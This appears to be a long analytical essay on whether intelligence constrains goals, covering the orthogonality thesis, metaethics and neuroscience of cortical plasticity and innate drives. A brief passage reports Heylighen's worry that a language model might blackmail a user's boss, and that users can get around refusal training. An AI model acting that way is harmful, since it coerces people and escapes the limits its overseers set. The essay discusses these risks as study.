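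The philosopher David Hume held that a belief without a desire cannot move anyone to act. The con artist who befriends the widow could believe that cheating her is wrong and still want only her money. The reader admitted the AI might dismiss the claim as absurd, but thought abstract reasoners treat claims about goodness like other facts. This supports Hume's view as much as the reader's, since people know many facts they have no wish to act on.

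Häggström says that morality would protect us only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and an agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument about paperclips. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* likewise notes that the strongest moral realist views would contradict the orthogonality thesis.

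Many philosophers accept parts of this view. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

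Even internalism may not be enough to limit which goals an intelligent agent can hold. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation". Other motives could outweigh that motivation, as when a shoplifter feels a twinge of conscience but still takes a coat.

Dung argues that a stronger form of internalism would not help either. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but feels no inclination to behave morally. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges that she ought to do anything, because they think a judgement without motivation isn't a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that it didn't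 mean what it said, which Dung says "is not comforting".

An opponent could reply that some moral knowledge does change what one wants. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* reports an argument by Pearce that pleasure and pain reveal a measure of value built into the world, so any advanced AI that could examine its own pleasure and pain would discover the moral facts. But the AI would have to be able to feel pain, and to care about pain that was not its own.

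The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, makes a more modest claim. He thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, intelligence and morality would tend to develop together, even if a mind could in principle have one without the other. The orthogonality thesis would then still be true, but much less alarming. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a few goals, which is a stronger claim than Railton's view requires.

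There is some historical evidence for a connection. In a summary of his article, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. However, many of them were among the regime's targets, and all had human drives and a human upbringing. We can't tell from this pattern whether their intelligence would have had the same effect without these. Dung replies to Railton that skill at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. This works if the connection Railton proposes concerns only skill, but it would fail if learning to reason well also tended to produce concern for others.

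Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman judge these routes insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for them.

Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe for us. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments suggest human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to defend that view. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if morality consists of maximising pleasure, a moral AI might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that the AI could spare the Milky Way for us and convert almost everything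 else.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses "natural alignment" for the hope that an AI will arrive at our moral values by itself, either because they are objectively true or because evolution tends to produce them. She thinks natural alignment is possible but would fail if people used those values to suppress the AI's autonomy, because the AI would then not want to keep them. Her warning implies that knowing the right values would not be enough to make the AI keep them.

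To picture the positions between these extremes, Armstrong suggested to Häggström treating an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it always ends at the one goal that morality prescribes. But there might also be several possible endpoints, as rain falling on different sides of a ridge ends up in different lakes. Reflection would then limit which goals a superintelligence could hold in the long run, but its starting point would determine which of them it reached.

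### Did evolution tie intelligence to values?

Knowing and wanting, which Hume separates, developed together in animals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this makes intelligence "inherently value-laden". An animal that tested every unfamiliar berry by eating it would soon die. Animals therefore evolved a dislike of bitterness, which makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill them. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term from Donald Campbell, because they reject bad choices before natural selection does. Perception serves the same purpose by picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background.

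How intelligence arose in animals does not by itself show what machines must be like. People learned arithmetic with brains that evolved to keep them alive, but a calculator can add without wanting to survive. But Heylighen also argues that any intelligence, whatever its origin, would need values, because without them it would have far too many possibilities to consider.

Heylighen uses chess as an example. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to examine. The real world has far more possibilities. A paperclip maker that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person. Its remedies would also interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would increase the risk of rust. Heylighen calls this explosion of possibilities the frame problem. He thinks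 that animals avoid it by using their many values to judge what is relevant, and that an agent with a single overriding goal could not.

This shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what deserves attention, but not that it needs humane values. A burglar and an architect notice different things about the same house, and both ignore nearly everything else. A paperclip maker could learn to pay attention to whatever had affected production before. It also doesn't have to find the best possible plan. Chess programs beat grandmasters without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, so a machine could pursue one goal very effectively without working out everything that might help.

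Heylighen's case is stronger for large language models, which learn both what is relevant and what is acceptable from human writing. He says that a model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. But his argument covers only what one kind of training produces, so it does not establish which minds are possible.

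His other claims also make the conclusion hard to accept. He believes AI has no inherent values and takes its goals from its users, who may include terrorists and blackmailers. He therefore wants developers to train models to refuse some requests, and he warns that users can sometimes get around this training. He also worries that a model trying to save its user's job might blackmail the user's boss. If the same model could help a charity or a blackmailer, depending on its user, its intelligence does not determine which goals it serves.

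Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that some abilities require particular final goals. Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that narrow skills, at least, do not. Systems trained on video games have learned to collect points very efficiently by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Such a system may need curiosity, but a superintelligence that loved discovery could satisfy its curiosity by experimenting on people.

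## Evidence on whether the cortex is general-purpose

Neuroscientists can test part of the claim that the brain is a general learner by changing the signals that a piece of cortex receives. If the whole cortex uses one learning procedure, a patch that normally processes sound should learn to process sight once it receives signals from the eye. If each patch evolved for a particular job, the patch should process the new signals poorly or continue to process them as sound.

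### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

Signals from the eye and the ear reach the cortex through separate relay stations in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an experiment on six ferrets, which were operated on one day after birth. The researchers cut the ear's relay off from its normal input and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the eye then grew into the ear's relay. The relay was still connected to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex now received signals from the eye along its usual route.

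Earlier experimenters mostly deprived animals of sight, often after the visual cortex had begun to organise itself. Such experiments can show that the cortex needs activity to develop, but not whether the pattern of that activity affects how the cortex develops.

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and cells with the same preferred angle sit together in groups. Several groups meet at points called pinwheels, around which the preferred angle rotates. When the rewired ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex also responded best to particular angles, and were as selective as cells in a normal visual cortex. They formed a cruder map, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the same images.

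The new signals also changed the wiring within the auditory cortex, which the surgeons had not touched. Tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in the rewired auditory cortex, the same number as in a normal visual cortex and three times as many as in a normal auditory cortex. The patches were larger and less regular than in the visual cortex, and Sharma and colleagues took such differences as signs that input can change the cortex only to a limited extent. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, had already found that each rewired cell responded to a larger part of the visual field than a normal cell.

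These cells would be little use for seeing if the rest of the brain treated their signals as sounds. To test whether it did, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of ferrets' brains. They trained the animals to go left when the normal side detected a light and right when they heard a sound, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, and the ferrets went left. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex made the animals much worse at detecting lights with that side, but not at detecting sounds. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired side, although its acuity was lower than normal.

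Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual, but their behaviour shows only that they grouped it with other lights. The result is still striking, because no ancestor of the ferret needed an auditory cortex that could process visual input, so evolution can't have prepared that cortex specifically for vision.

### Seeing with the tongue or by echoes

Researchers can test the same idea without surgery by using devices that deliver pictures through another sense. The BrainPort, for example, turns the picture from a small camera into mild electrical pulses on a grid of electrodes that rests on the tongue. With practice, blind users can locate objects and recognise simple shapes. In 2005 Maurice Ptito and colleagues trained people for a week to use a similar tongue display to tell which way a shape was facing. After training, the signals from the tongue activated the visual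 cortex of participants who had been blind from birth, but not that of sighted participants who had learned the same task.

Some blind people avoid obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale scanned the brains of two blind men skilled at this as the men listened to recordings of clicks with and without echoes. The echoes increased activity in the men's visual cortex but not in their auditory cortex, and had no such effect on sighted listeners.

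People did not evolve to read pictures with the tongue, so users have to learn how. This is evidence against a module that works only with signals from the eye. It doesn't rule out an innate program that analyses shapes using information from any sense, and activity in the visual cortex does not by itself show what that cortex is doing.

### Makin and Krakauer's case for latent abilities

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that neuroscientists have misread this kind of evidence for decades. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections, but deny that a region of cortex ever takes on a new function. According to *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's summary of the article, the brain instead uses "latent capacities that have been present since birth".

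They count a region as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and the result affects behaviour.

Their example from mice shows how a region can seem to meet these conditions without doing so. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, but every patch also contains some cells that respond to neighbouring whiskers. After researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, cells in the surrounding patches that already responded to that whisker became more responsive, but only once the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. No new cells began responding to it. A map showing only the strongest response at each point could make the neighbouring patches appear to have changed function.

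Makin and Krakauer treat the ferrets as the hardest case for their view. The auditory cortex received a new input, developed a map of angles and guided behaviour. But the behaviour they discuss was detecting a light, which does not require such a map. They conclude that the auditory cortex already had a general ability to detect signals and applied it to a new source. They also quote the original researchers' suggestion that the main sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the signals.

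Their account leaves out the striped patterns. Discriminating these takes more than noticing a light come on, although it doesn't prove that the ferrets were using the map of angles. Researchers who rewired newborn hamsters found that animals without a visual cortex never learned to discriminate stripes or squares if they had also lost the auditory cortex. This suggests that a rewired auditory cortex can support some pattern vision.

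Mountcastle's theory of cortical uniformity would predict the similarity between sensory areas. Cannell's argument only requires the auditory cortex to apply the same procedure to whatever signals it receives. Makin and Krakauer disagree with him about how far the similarity extends. They leave open whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different structure. The ferret studies can't answer this because they tested only auditory areas.

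### Deaf cats, cataracts and amputees

Cats that are born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Lomber and colleagues, whose work Makin and Krakauer review, cooled parts of the cats' auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. When they cooled a region that hearing cats use to locate sounds, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things by sight. Cooling the same region did not affect the vision of hearing cats. In deaf cats, the region seems to still work out where things are, but using information from the eyes.

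In another experiment, cooling an area of visual cortex left deaf and hearing cats equally unable to locate things by sight, so the auditory cortex could not replace it. Deaf cats also kept the ability to process sound. When researchers gave them cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, cells in one of the regions that had been helping with vision responded to sound much as they do in hearing cats, and only a few still responded to sight.

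Makin and Krakauer find the same pattern in blind people. In sighted people, one region of the visual cortex responds to the sight of bodies. In blind people, that region responds when they feel the shape of a hand or recognise a body's outline through a device that conveys shapes by sound. Such regions can work with more than one sense, but they are less flexible than a blank patch of cortex that could learn anything.

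Makin and Krakauer think practice could explain blind people's unusual skills in touch and echolocation. In one study of touch, blind participants began with an advantage over sighted ones, but it disappeared after up to four days of training.

The best evidence that deprived cortex keeps its original function may come from children born with dense cataracts. Surgeons have removed the cataracts from children as old as 12, who could see something immediately. They were even susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like railway tracks make two equal lines look unequal. If other senses had taken over the visual cortex completely, removing the cataracts should have had little effect. The result also casts some doubt on the suggestion that people acquire a similar illusion, the Müller-Lyer, by growing up among square buildings.

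Some of the children may have had a little vision before surgery, which could have helped their brains develop. Makin and Krakauer reply that visual circuits in fish develop even without any activity, but fish have no mammalian cortex. The children also don't gain normal sight. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that people who gain sight late typically have severe visual impairments, and that each week of delay in operating on an infant makes the child's later vision less sharp. The visual cortex evidently keeps some organisation without sight, but it needs early experience to work well.

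Amputees provide the clearest recent evidence that the cortex's map of the body is stable. In monkeys that had lost the feeling in an arm, researchers had found that the hand area of the cortex began to respond to touches on the face, which looked as if one region had taken over another. Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. The participants tapped their fingers before the operation and tried to move their missing fingers after it. A program trained on the scans from before the amputation could identify which missing finger a participant was trying to move, with accuracies from 67% to 90% at their last scans. The lip area of the cortex did not spread into the hand area.

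Three people are a small sample, but scanning the same people before and after amputation avoids having to compare amputees with other people. The results are still weak evidence for or against the universal learning machine hypothesis, which is about how the hand's area came to represent the hand. Learned skills can also outlast the experience that produced them, as when an adult still remembers a childhood language after decades abroad. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have seen remapping in children.

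Infants who have strokes around the time of birth are a better test, because their brains have had little time to learn. If any spare patch of cortex could learn any job, these infants should recover well, but Makin and Krakauer report that most develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, because some children whose strokes damage the usual language regions on the left go on to speak normally using the matching regions on the right. But the right side also contributes to language in healthy people, so it is not taking on an entirely new function.

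This is strong evidence against the idea that all parts of the cortex are interchangeable. It is less of a problem for Cannell's version of the hypothesis, which includes an innate rough architecture. The matching region on the right receives many of the same signals as the one on the left, so we would expect a general learning procedure to acquire language there. A large stroke also damages the connections that carry the signals, and no learning procedure can make up for missing input.

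### Replies from research on blindness

The evidence used to challenge Makin and Krakauer comes mainly from people born blind. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, argue that an infant's cortex can take on many functions, much as a stem cell can become many kinds of tissue. They think innate connections limit which functions are possible, but that the same connections can lead to different functions depending on experience.

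Their argument relies on cases where the visual cortex seems to do something quite unlike seeing. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken language. The response is stronger for sentences with more complicated grammar, and people with a stronger response do better on tests of grammar. Parts of the visual cortex also respond to mental arithmetic, and the response varies with the difficulty of the problem. A region that analyses shapes could plausibly also analyse shapes felt by touch, but it is hard to see how shape analysis would help anyone understand grammar.

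Makin and Krakauer say that the results of experiments on such complex tasks have many other possible explanations. To show that the visual cortex contributes to a skill, researchers have to disrupt it and see whether the skill suffers. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille. But the pulses can affect other parts of the brain too. They also disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch in the reading hand, which is odd if that area still does most of the processing for Braille.

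Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. They don't think stronger responses to existing inputs are enough to explain why the visual cortex becomes sensitive to grammar or to the difficulty of a sum. However, they don't claim anyone has proved that the visual cortex performs new computations.

Both sides need to know what the visual cortex is like at birth. *Against cortical reorganisation* mostly uses sighted people and hearing animals as the standard for normal, and treats anything found in them as a latent ability. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares resting brain scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults, measuring how closely activity in the visual cortex rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain. In sighted adults, the visual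 cortex is more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, while in blind adults its link to the prefrontal cortex is the stronger one.

The infants' secondary visual areas, which further process signals from the primary visual cortex, resembled those of blind adults more than those of sighted adults. The overall pattern of links had a correlation of 0.72 with the pattern in blind adults and 0.52 with that in sighted adults. The infants' primary visual cortex fell between the two groups. So the brain does not simply start out like a sighted adult's and then change if a person is blind, and sight may change it as well. However, eLife's editors and reviewers noted that the design cannot separate the effects of experience from changes that would happen after birth anyway.

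Both sides can use this result. Makin and Krakauer could say that the links to the prefrontal cortex exist from birth, so blind adults' visual cortex is not receiving a new input. Saccone and colleagues could reply that the same early links lead to sight in sighted people and to grammar in blind people. A difference between blind adults and the infants favours the second reading. In blind adults, the visual areas that respond to language have strong links to the prefrontal areas that also respond to language, and the same is true for arithmetic. The infants showed no such matching.

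Lénia Amaral, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues found that each blind person's visual cortex has its own pattern of connections (Medical Xpress, *Study uncovers unique brain plasticity*, 2024). Striem-Amit suggests that it may serve different purposes in different people. If so, the genome alone can't determine its function, though different connections don't yet prove that the function differs.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cardin, Grin and colleagues (2020), in *Crossmodal reorganisation in deafness*, had already argued that some functions can be preserved while others change. Saccone and colleagues agree with Makin and Krakauer that inborn connections constrain what a region can do, and Cannell's rough architecture would include such connections. The two sides disagree about whether a region's own circuits also limit it to one kind of computation.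 Evidence from grammar and arithmetic suggests that some regions are not limited in this way, but it is not yet conclusive.

### Two results on faces

Face recognition is often cited as an example of an evolved module. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that they had raised macaques without letting them see faces. The monkeys' caretakers wore welding masks. Macaques normally develop patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The deprived monkeys did not, although they developed patches for other categories, such as hands, and their basic map of the visual field was normal. They also lacked the usual preference for looking at faces.

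N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported what seems to be the opposite result in 2020. People blind from birth lay in a scanner and explored 3D-printed models with their hands. The part of the brain where sighted people have their face area responded more strongly to models of faces than to models of other objects.

The two results are compatible if location and function have different causes. Blind people know faces by touch and people by their voices, so they may have learned what a face is without sight. Innate connections to other regions, such as those involved in social life, might then determine where the brain stores this knowledge. Ratan Murty and colleagues favour an explanation based on such long-range connections. The monkeys presumably had the right connections but saw no faces from which a visual patch could learn. They could have touched their own faces,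 but the researchers tested them with pictures, which would not reveal anything they had learned by touch.

This would fit a shared rough architecture like Cannell's, but there are other ways to explain the results. The species differ, and a face module might exist at birth and wither without visual input in monkeys, while touch keeps it going in blind people. The macaque study shows that experience is necessary for the patches to form or to survive, and it can't tell us which. (Whether newborns also have a simple innate face detector in the brainstem is a separate question.)

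### What a child hears and what a model reads

Deep learning provides a different kind of evidence, because a single type of network, the transformer, can learn to handle text, images and sound. But children learn language from far less data than transformers do, which is one reason to suspect that the brain learns in another way.

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of language models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, this is 27 trillion words, more than 300,000 times what a child hears by the age of 12.

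Children may need so little language data because they are born with programs for language, as a supporter of evolved modularity could argue, but there are other possible explanations. The comparison with a language model is uneven, because the child also sees, touches things and gets answers when she speaks, while the model learns about law, chemistry and dozens of languages as well as grammar. The brain may also have a better learning algorithm, or a prior made up of broad assumptions, like those Byrnes suggests, that are not specific to language.

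The BabyLM competition shows how much of the gap remains when a model learns from an amount of text closer to a child's. Its main track limits entrants to 100 million words. On the competition's tests, many of which concern grammar, the best entries in 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words, according to the organisers. In 2024, no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and scores tended to rise with the amount of computation. Because entrants could train on the same text many times, the organisers limited them to ten passes in 2025.

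Learning from a child's own surroundings is harder, but a simple model can learn some words this way. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. Given a word such as "ball", the network picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in program for learning words, although the researchers had trained its vision system separately on the child's videos.

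These results weaken the argument that grammar and simple nouns can't be learned from a child's experience without a language module. They don't show that children learn this way, and no model trained only on a child's experience can yet do what a twelve-year-old can. The remaining gap might reflect many specialised programs, a few broad assumptions or a better algorithm, and we can't tell which from its size.

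### What if the brain is modular?

A superintelligence could have goals very different from ours even if the evidence eventually favours Cosmides and Tooby's view that the mind consists largely of evolved programs. The argument that a general learner can be given any goal would then lose its main example, since the brain would no longer be evidence that a single procedure can learn nearly everything. But if people love their children or resent cheats because they have inherited programs for doing so, a machine without those programs might do neither.

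If the brain is modular, a machine trained on human experience would be less likely to become human-like. If much of what people care about comes from innate programs, the machine could have the data and still lack the programs that people use to turn it into values. To give it human-like goals, developers might have to reproduce many separate programs instead of a few simple rewards.

Modularity could make alien goals less likely if general intelligence depends on a collection of evolved programs, some of which bring human-like wants with them. Developers would then have to copy those wants to build an intelligent machine. However, today's AI systems already do a wide range of intellectual work without anyone having built in a program for choosing a mate or avoiding snakes. These systems may have picked up some human dispositions from human writing, but knowing what people want need not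 mean wanting it too, as in the example of the con artist and the widow.

Most of the experiments on the cortex also concern perception and language, not what animals want. On Byrnes's account, an animal could have a completely general cortex and still inherit many desires, because those come from the steering subsystem.

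## Evidence on where human goals come from

An animal's desires may come mainly from the steering subsystem, the small and mostly innate part of the brain that supplies rewards. If a few simple rewards, such as food, comfort and novelty, are enough to make children kind, a machine with similar rewards and a similar upbringing might become kind too. But if kindness, shame and friendship each depend on their own innate machinery, a learner without that machinery could take part in the same conversations without ever coming to care about anyone.

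In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes writes that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and that they understood language, science and other people and could carry out elaborate plans. He says such people can correctly answer quiz questions about honour or justice but aren't motivated by either. He thinks they lack some of the usual social instincts but still have others, because they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, and their upbringing might have made them this way. But if Byrnes is right, intelligence and human company are not enough to make someone care about others.

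### Circuits for company, mating and noticing faces

In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues published a cell atlas of the mouse brain, which sorts cells into types largely by which genes are active in them. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, reports that a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which make up most of the steering subsystem.

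Marblestone argues that this is what we should expect if the rest of the brain mainly learns. The genome can build a learning system by repeating a few kinds of cell, as it does with the cerebellum's granule cells, but a system that holds many specific instructions needs more varied parts. However, a cell type doesn't necessarily correspond to a drive, because the brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, and the hypothalamus also regulates temperature and hormones. The atlas therefore suggests where the most specialised designs evolved, but not how many of them produce rewards.

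Studies of particular circuits provide more direct evidence. A mouse that has been alone for a while seeks company and interacts more than usual when it finds it. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that help to control this need, much as other circuits control hunger. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's current drive with social contact to determine whether it mates. So some social desires have dedicated circuits, at least in mice, though wanting company is very different from wanting one's companions to be happy.

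Innate machinery can also affect what a young animal pays attention to. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes writes that there is some evidence of a face detector in the human superior colliculus, though it actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he adds that he isn't certain the superior colliculus itself does such calculations, because a neighbouring structure might do some or all of them. He also warns that one can't always take the papers on this subject at face value.

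A baby with this detector would look at faces, and perhaps at face-like objects such as electrical sockets. This could start a long chain of learning, though it isn't itself affection. Marblestone describes a computer model, published by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in 2012, that begins with an innate detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so the model learns what hands look like. If it also has a face detector that draws attention to the eyes, it can learn to tell where someone is looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. A child who can do this can attend to the same things as her parents, which helps her imitate them and work out what they are thinking. The model shows that two crude detectors could be enough to start this process, but it isn't evidence that babies learn this way.

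### What twins can tell us about values

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in a trait goes with variation in genes. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal ones, genes are a likely reason, provided that people don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait. The simplest formula is

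heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose the political views of identical twins have a correlation of 0.6, and those of fraternal twins 0.4. Genetic differences then account for 0.4 of the variation (the heritability), growing up in the same family accounts for 0.2, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.4.

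In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory, in which people inherit only a few crude rewards and learn the rest, gives genes too small a role. He cites a 2015 survey of twin research that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Most of those traits were not values, but he also lists studies that found some heritability in vegetarianism, religious belief, sensitivity to injustice and attitudes towards dishonesty. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%.

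Miller adds that heritability often rises as people grow up, whereas it should fall if genes only set up some rewards before birth and experience did everything else. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found a similar rise in the heritability of children's helpfulness between the ages of two and seven.

Byrnes does not find the rise surprising. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but whose sheltered childhood keeps her from hearing any. By adulthood she has met many people and read many books, so she is much more likely to have come across such ideas and taken to them. Her genes therefore have more influence on her politics at forty than at ten. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what sort of reward would have this effect.

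Pope, who co-developed shard theory, replied to Miller with a guess that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. High heritability is compatible with a short list of drives because people could inherit the same few drives in different strengths. Three drives that each come in ten strengths would give 1,000 combinations, and each combination could lead a person towards different friends, books and beliefs.

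Heritability also doesn't measure how innate a trait is. Genes build our hands, but most differences in how many hands people have come from accidents, so the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero. In the same way, if everyone had an equally strong innate drive for friendship, twin studies would not detect it. Conversely, vegetarianism is heritable, but it is very unlikely that we evolved a drive for it. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they miss the effects that culture has on everyone in it.

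The twin results are evidence against the idea that experience alone determines a person's values. Children raised in the same home can turn out differently partly because of their genes, so we can't assume that a human upbringing would give a machine any particular set of values.

### How can a fixed circuit reward a new idea?

A man makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, and feels ashamed. If shame depends on an innate circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem, something must connect that circuit to the idea of an admired colleague. He had no such idea at birth, and neither did his distant ancestors. As Turner argued about the fear of death, the genome can't specify the connection in advance because nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent the idea. Marblestone uses a similar example and calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist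 Stevan Harnad's term for how abstract symbols get connected to things in the world.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the same puzzle to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make us want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can connect a sensor for it to the neurons that deliver rewards. But we have no sensor for being in good standing with other people, which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information. Sutskever feels strongly that our social desires are innate and thinks many of them evolved quite recently, but said he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution produced them.

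Sutskever then considered and rejected the idea that evolution might have made us care about whatever is represented at certain coordinates in the cortex, where most regions are in about the same place in everyone. He rejected it because surgeons have removed half the brain from some children, and the regions that would have been in the missing half moved to the other one. He probably overstates how complete this recovery is, given how many children have lasting disabilities after a large stroke. But even if only some functions move, a desire that depended on fixed coordinates should disappear when its region is lost, and he says that people with all kinds of brain conditions still tend to care what others think of them.

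### Byrnes's Thought Assessors

Byrnes had published a possible answer before Sutskever's interview. He proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small circuits, called Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another how rewarding a thought will be. Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

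Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes starts from the idea that laughter evolved as a signal of play. When two wolf pups play-fight, such signals make the game less likely to turn into a real fight, which would be dangerous for both. He suggests that a circuit in the human hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when a social situation has some signs of danger but stronger signs of safety, such as when a grandfather tickles a baby.

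At first, the baby laughs only because of this innate circuit. Meanwhile, a Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in her cortex, including some that have begun to represent her grandfather's wiggling fingers. Whenever the innate circuit triggers a laugh, the assessor compares this with its prediction and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Suppose 1 means a laugh, 0 means none, and each adjustment halves the error. The prediction is 0 the first time she sees the fingers, 0.5 after one tickling, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three, and about 0.94 after four. The neurons that represent the sofa may also have been active, but she often sees the sofa when nobody is tickling her. The assessor then predicts too much laughter, so the connections from the sofa neurons weaken.

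The assessor also sends its prediction back to the steering subsystem, which can react as if the tickling had begun. The baby now laughs before the fingers touch her. This solves the wiring problem, because the genome only has to connect an assessor to the laughter circuit. The assessor learns which neurons are useful, so the genome doesn't have to specify which ones represent the fingers. As she grows up, the useful neurons can represent more abstract things. At thirty, she may laugh when a friend describes calling his new boss "Mum", which combines a slight social threat with the knowledge that nothing terrible happened.

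A prediction that can cause the reaction it predicts could keep confirming itself, so the assessor still needs sensory evidence to correct it. The assessor must also keep learning, because the concepts it uses change. A father's idea of his daughter changes greatly between the ages of two and twenty, yet he usually goes on loving her. The same problem would be harder for a machine whose ideas changed faster than ours.

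Another difficulty is that people are often thinking about something else when an innate reaction occurs. If a spider appears while a man is daydreaming about a singer, an assessor could learn to make him nervous when he thinks of the singer. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and that assessors learn little or nothing from what people imagine.

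Byrnes uses the same idea to explain how we can respond to other people's feelings. When a woman sees her friend Ahmed, an innate circuit registers that she is thinking about another person, and for a fraction of a second her brain stops attending to signals from her own body. Any feeling her cortex represents in that moment is probably her idea of what Ahmed feels, so the steering subsystem can treat it as his. Byrnes proposes that a single circuit, which he calls the compassion/spite circuit, uses this to make us want people we like to feel good and people we hate to feel bad. He thinks it also produces the desire to be liked, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us.

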